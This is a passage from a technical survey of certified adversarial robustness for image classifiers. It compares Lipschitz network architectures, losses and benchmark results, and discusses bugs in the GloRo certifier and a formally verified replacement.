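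GloRo's extra score depends only on the closest rival class. EMMA, the loss introduced with LiResNet, instead raises the scores of all the wrong classes before computing cross-entropy. According to Brau and colleagues, the size of the increase adapts to each image's runner-up class, so the loss requires a large radius mainly where a rival is close.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a loss designed to prevent training from enlarging margins that are already large. An earlier method subtracted a multiple of every positive margin from the loss, which rewards large margins without limit. The logit annealing loss multiplies the version with offset and temperature by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability that the shifted scores give to the true class. With β = 2, the factor is 0.25 at p =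 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.9.

They justify this with a theorem that the average margin loss on the training set is at least the error rate, minus twice a measure of the networks' flexibility, minus a small sampling term. For L-Lipschitz networks, they bound the flexibility by L/τ times the average length of an input, where τ is the margin at which the loss reaches zero. But a uniform mid-grey CIFAR image has length 0.5 × √3072, or about 28. With L = τ = 1, the theorem therefore guarantees only that a loss between 0 and 1 is greater than about −56, which doesn't show that these networks lack capacity.

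The experiments are stronger evidence for the logit annealing loss than the theorem is. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the unlimited reward and 0.284 with logit annealing. The radii also varied more with the unlimited reward (variance 0.100) than with annealing (0.080).

### Certified accuracy on small images

*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) extended LiResNet with eight orthogonal dense layers of 2,048 neurons. It also added training images generated by EDM, a diffusion model, after discarding the 20% of them on which a separate classifier had the lowest confidence. The new version reached a CRA of 78.1% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, up from 70.0% for the original LiResNet, which used images from an older generator.

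The table compares this network, marked "Recipe", with BRONet and LipNeXt. BRONet uses BRO layers and logit annealing. LipNeXt uses orthogonal matrices and shifts, and is trained with EMMA. The figures come from Lai and colleagues and from Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt paper. The table also includes AOL for its result at the largest radius.

| Data set | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
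|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136M | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Recipe | 83M | no | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64M | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Recipe | 83M | yes | 87.0% | 78.1% | 66.1% | 53.1% |
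| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Recipe | 83M | no | 53.0% | 40.2% | 28.3% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | no | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 64M | no | 53.3% | 41.3% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
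| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256M | no | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Recipe | 83M | yes | 61.0% | 48.4% | 36.9% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | yes | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256M | yes | 62.1% | 51.2% | 38.5% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Recipe | 83M | no | 40.9% | 26.2% | 15.7% | 8.9% |
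| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75M | no | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 64M | no | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256M | no | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

The original LiResNet paper reported up to 30.7% on Tiny-ImageNet at 36/255, well above the 26.2% given here for its successor, so the later networks' lead on that data set may be smaller than it looks. For the largest SLL network on CIFAR-10 at 108/255, *Recipe* lists 51.3%, while the two later papers list 47.1%. If the higher figure is right, SLL rather than AOL has the best result there without generated images.

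The 512M LipNeXt result on CIFAR-100 is also odd. Doubling the parameters raised CRA by 4.0 points at 36/255 but by only 0.7 at 72/255. The paper gives one figure per setting, so a repeat run would help show whether the jump is real.

### ImageNet

LipNeXt's ImageNet results at radii of 36/255 and 1 come from separately trained models, so the table gives an ordinary accuracy for each.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | Accuracy, radius-1 model | CRA at 1 |
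|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023) | 51M | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| Recipe | 83M | yes | 49.0% | 38.3% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | 2 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

A radius of 36/255 is a much weaker requirement on ImageNet than on CIFAR, because the images are larger. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each value by only 0.09 of a brightness step, compared with 0.65 on CIFAR. At a radius of 1, the change on ImageNet is 0.66 of a step. By this measure, the 22.4% at radius 1 is more comparable to the CIFAR results at 36/255.

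### Where the gains came from

Generated images have raised CRA more than any recent change of layer. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, they added 8.3 points to the *Recipe* network, 7.7 to BRONet and 6.0 to the 256M LipNeXt. Without them, switching from the *Recipe* network to a LipNeXt of similar size added only 1.4 points. On ImageNet, two million generated images brought the 86M BRONet within half a point of a LipNeXt with more than twenty times as many parameters.

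However, the generated images bring in information from outside CIFAR, because the classifier that filtered them for *Recipe* had been pretrained on 940 million other photographs.

More data also helps less and less. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that each doubling of the training set adds about 5% to CRA on CIFAR-10. Going from CIFAR-10's 50,000 images to four million is more than six doublings, which would add over 30 points by that rule. The actual gain was about 8 points, which suggests that the rule fails over so wide a range or that generated images help much less than real ones.

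Lai and colleagues measured the other changes separately on ImageNet. The logit annealing loss raised their LiResNet baseline's CRA at a radius of 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. A pooling layer that preserves length then raised it to 37.1%, and BRO layers raised it to 37.6%, so the loss contributed more than the BRO layers did.

They also tested seven kinds of layer in the same basic architecture, with logit annealing and generated images. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, CRA ranged from 76.4% for LOT, which had only two backbone layers because of its memory use, to 78.3% for BRO. SLL, the residual block with a bound of 1, reached 76.8%, compared with 78.1% for LiResNet's own linear blocks. This gap of 1.3 points is much smaller than the 7.4 points in the LiResNet paper's test of the same substitution, which supports the suspicion that the earlier training settings didn't suit SLL.

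Enlarging a network raises CRA in some settings and lowers it in others. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64M to 256M parameters raised CRA on CIFAR-10 by 2.0 points at a radius of 36/255 but lowered it by 2.6 points at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute the loss of robustness in their larger models to overfitting on a small data set. On 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, quadrupling the width of a 32-block network raised CRA from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Adding depth at a fixed width helped less, giving 26.9% with 64 blocks and 26.8% with 128.

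### Does a Lipschitz limit cost accuracy?

The best Lipschitz network in the table trained without generated images classifies 85.0% of CIFAR-10 correctly, while Sedghi and colleagues' ordinary 32-layer residual network reaches 93.8%. Researchers disagree about the cause of this gap.

*Recipe* attributes the limits on certified robustness to limited capacity and loose bounds. Hu and colleagues cite theoretical results that robust classification needs more capacity than ordinary classification, and note that LiResNet could not overfit CIFAR-10's training images. They also suspect that slight looseness in each block's bound multiplies with depth, so that training holds the true Lipschitz constant far below the intended limit.

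Béthune and colleagues argued in 2022 that the loss sets the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) builds on this argument. Dividing the scores of a network with Lipschitz constant L = 100 by 100 gives L = 1 without changing any decision or certified radius, so a limit of L = 1 excludes no classifier with a finite Lipschitz constant. The division does change the loss, because cross-entropy on the divided scores equals cross-entropy on the original scores with a temperature of 100.

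This argument holds for ordinary accuracy if the architecture allows the scores to shrink. In a network of strictly orthogonal layers, for example, you can't simply divide the weights by 100. The argument doesn't show that a network can have both high accuracy and large certified radii. If a network's proved bound is a million and its true constant is 100, dividing the scores by a million keeps the accuracy but leaves certified radii 10,000 times smaller than the true constant allows. Accuracy at a given radius depends on the network's capacity and on how tight the bound is.

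The training loss sets the balance between accuracy and CRA, while data and capacity affect how high both can be. LipNeXt provides evidence for both claims. Its one-billion-parameter architecture classified 55.9% of ImageNet correctly when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 40.2% when trained for a radius of 1. The layers and the Lipschitz limit were the same, so most of that difference comes from the training objective. But generated images raised accuracy and CRA together on both CIFAR data sets, which the loss alone can't explain.

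LiST chooses the point automatically by adjusting L during training. It uses calibration, which means that predictions made with 80% confidence, for example, are right about 80% of the time. A standard way to calibrate a finished network is to divide its scores by a temperature T chosen on held-out images. If the network is overconfident, the best T is above 1. After each epoch e, LiST measures this best temperature and sets

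L_{e+1} = L_e / T_e.

Overconfidence thus tightens the Lipschitz limit, and underconfidence relaxes it. In Chiron and colleagues' experiment, four starting values of L converged to the same final value, where T = 1. LiST then freezes L and adds the held-out images to the training set.

The right Lipschitz limit L is hard to guess in advance. In one comparison of networks trained with different fixed limits, the network with L of about 32 was best calibrated. A network trained with L = 1 needed its scores multiplied by only about 1.85 for calibration, because it had learned a smoother, less accurate function. With L = 32, a certificate at radius 36/255 requires a margin of about 6.4.

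Calibration is a reasonable way to choose L when nobody has specified a radius, but the rule doesn't include one, so the L it gives may not suit a particular threat. Chiron and colleagues let users change the offset in the loss to favour accuracy or robustness, and LiST then finds a calibrated L for that offset.

### Randomized smoothing at the same radius

*Recipe* reported in 2023 that variants of randomized smoothing led the public ranking of certified defences, noticeably ahead of Lipschitz methods. LipNeXt's published figures can be compared with those for randomized smoothing on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, where Cohen and colleagues' smoothed network certified 49% of test images in 2019.

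A model's CRA can't rise as the radius grows, so the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt trained for a radius of 36/255 (0.141) certifies at most 41.2% at 0.5. The version trained for a radius of 1 classifies only 41.0% of unperturbed inputs correctly, so its CRA at 0.5 can't exceed 41.0%. A third version trained for 0.5 is also unlikely to reach 49% at that radius, because its CRA at 36/255 would then be at least 49%, higher than that of the model trained for 36/255.

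Smoothing from 2019 is thus at least 7.8 points ahead at this radius. Smoothing papers typically test on 500 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which gives a sampling error of about 4 points either way. That is too small to explain the gap.

Lipschitz certificates remain much faster to compute than smoothing certificates, most clearly in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) report certifying 1,024 × 1,024 street scenes in under 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than smoothing for comparable certificates.

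Comparisons with adversarial training need the same care about radii and norms. Brau and colleagues cite an accuracy of 74% under attack for the best adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Attack tests on CIFAR-10 often allow every pixel value to change by 8/255. Such a change can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, about twelve times the usual certified radius of 36/255, so accuracy in these tests can't be compared directly with CRA at that radius.

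### Flaws in a certifier

The margin certificate is a theorem, but the program that applies it can still be wrong. For example, GloRo estimates spectral norms by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. If the iteration stops early and underestimates the norm of each of 20 layers by 1%, the computed Lipschitz constant is too low and every certified radius is about 22% too large.

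*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three more flaws in the published GloRo code. The most striking one is in power iteration. After each round, the code rescales its vector to length 1, adding 10⁻⁹ to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. When a layer's weights are very small, 10⁻⁹ is larger than the vector's length before rescaling, so the vector shrinks with every round and the estimate of the norm comes out far too low.

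To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained a network on MNIST to 98.45% accuracy without robustness training. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This leaves a ReLU network's output essentially unchanged, but GloRo's certifier reported a CRA of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58 for the modified network. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images, so the true robust accuracy was at most 13.2%.

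The code also mishandles ties. To compute the score of the "not certified" class, it should leave out only the winning class and take the highest rival, but it leaves out every class whose score equals the winner's. If all the scores are equal, no rival remains, and the code certifies the prediction at any radius, although the input lies exactly on a decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find such inputs for models trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

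The last flaw is rounding error. When the weights are about 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest normal number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the code computes a Lipschitz constant of exactly zero and certifies every input as robust.

These attacks require someone to tamper with the weights or construct a special input. They matter most to anyone who downloads a model and trusts its certificates. They don't show that the published results for normally trained models are badly wrong, and Tobler and colleagues' measurements in the next table suggest that those results aren't.

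### A verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks a proof that the code meets its specification. The program uses Gram iteration, which bounds each norm from above, and computes with exact fractions. To keep the fractions short, it cuts matrix entries to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error back to the norm. It also rounds square roots up. The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

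They applied both certifiers to the same normally trained networks.

| Data set | Radius | Accuracy | Verified CRA | Difference from GloRo's figure | Time to bound the norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | −0.01 points | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | −0.03 points | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | −0.22 points | 19 hours |

The program bounds the norms once, and each certificate then takes about 8 milliseconds, but it handles only dense ReLU networks without biases. Its 35.95% on CIFAR-10 is less than half the 78.1% that *Recipe* reached with unverified code at the same radius. Tobler and colleagues think it may be possible to extend the method to convolutions.

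### Rounding inside the network

The verified proof also assumes that the network computes its scores exactly, while real networks round at every step. Some layers add approximation errors too, such as SOC, which truncates a series. Lai and colleagues found that LOT, which approximates a matrix square root iteratively, can lose orthogonality even with 64-bit numbers if its starting weights are unsuitable. BRO avoids approximation error by using an exact formula, but its computations are still subject to rounding.

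Low precision makes rounding errors larger. LipNeXt trains with bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. A certificate at 36/255 needs a margin of 0.2, or about three such steps. Rounding can also push the norms of the weight matrices above 1. A 32-block LipNeXt multiplies by two such matrices per block. If rounding raised each norm by 0.2%, the layer product bound would be 1.14, and the reported radii would be 14% too large. Hu and colleagues do not analyse how rounding affects their certificates.

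Much of this is easy to fix after training. One can bound the norm of each finished matrix from above in high precision and use the product as L. Errors in the scores need an additional allowance. Suppose that every computed score is within r of its exact value, for every input inside the certified ball. The computed margin at x may then be too high by 2r, and rounding at the perturbed input may shift the comparison by another 2r. A safe certificate therefore requires

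computed margin > √2 Lε + 4r.

Proving a value for r is the difficult part, because the value has to cover every operation in the network and every input in the ball. Tobler and colleagues leave this to future work and suggest adapting existing methods for proving limits on floating-point error.
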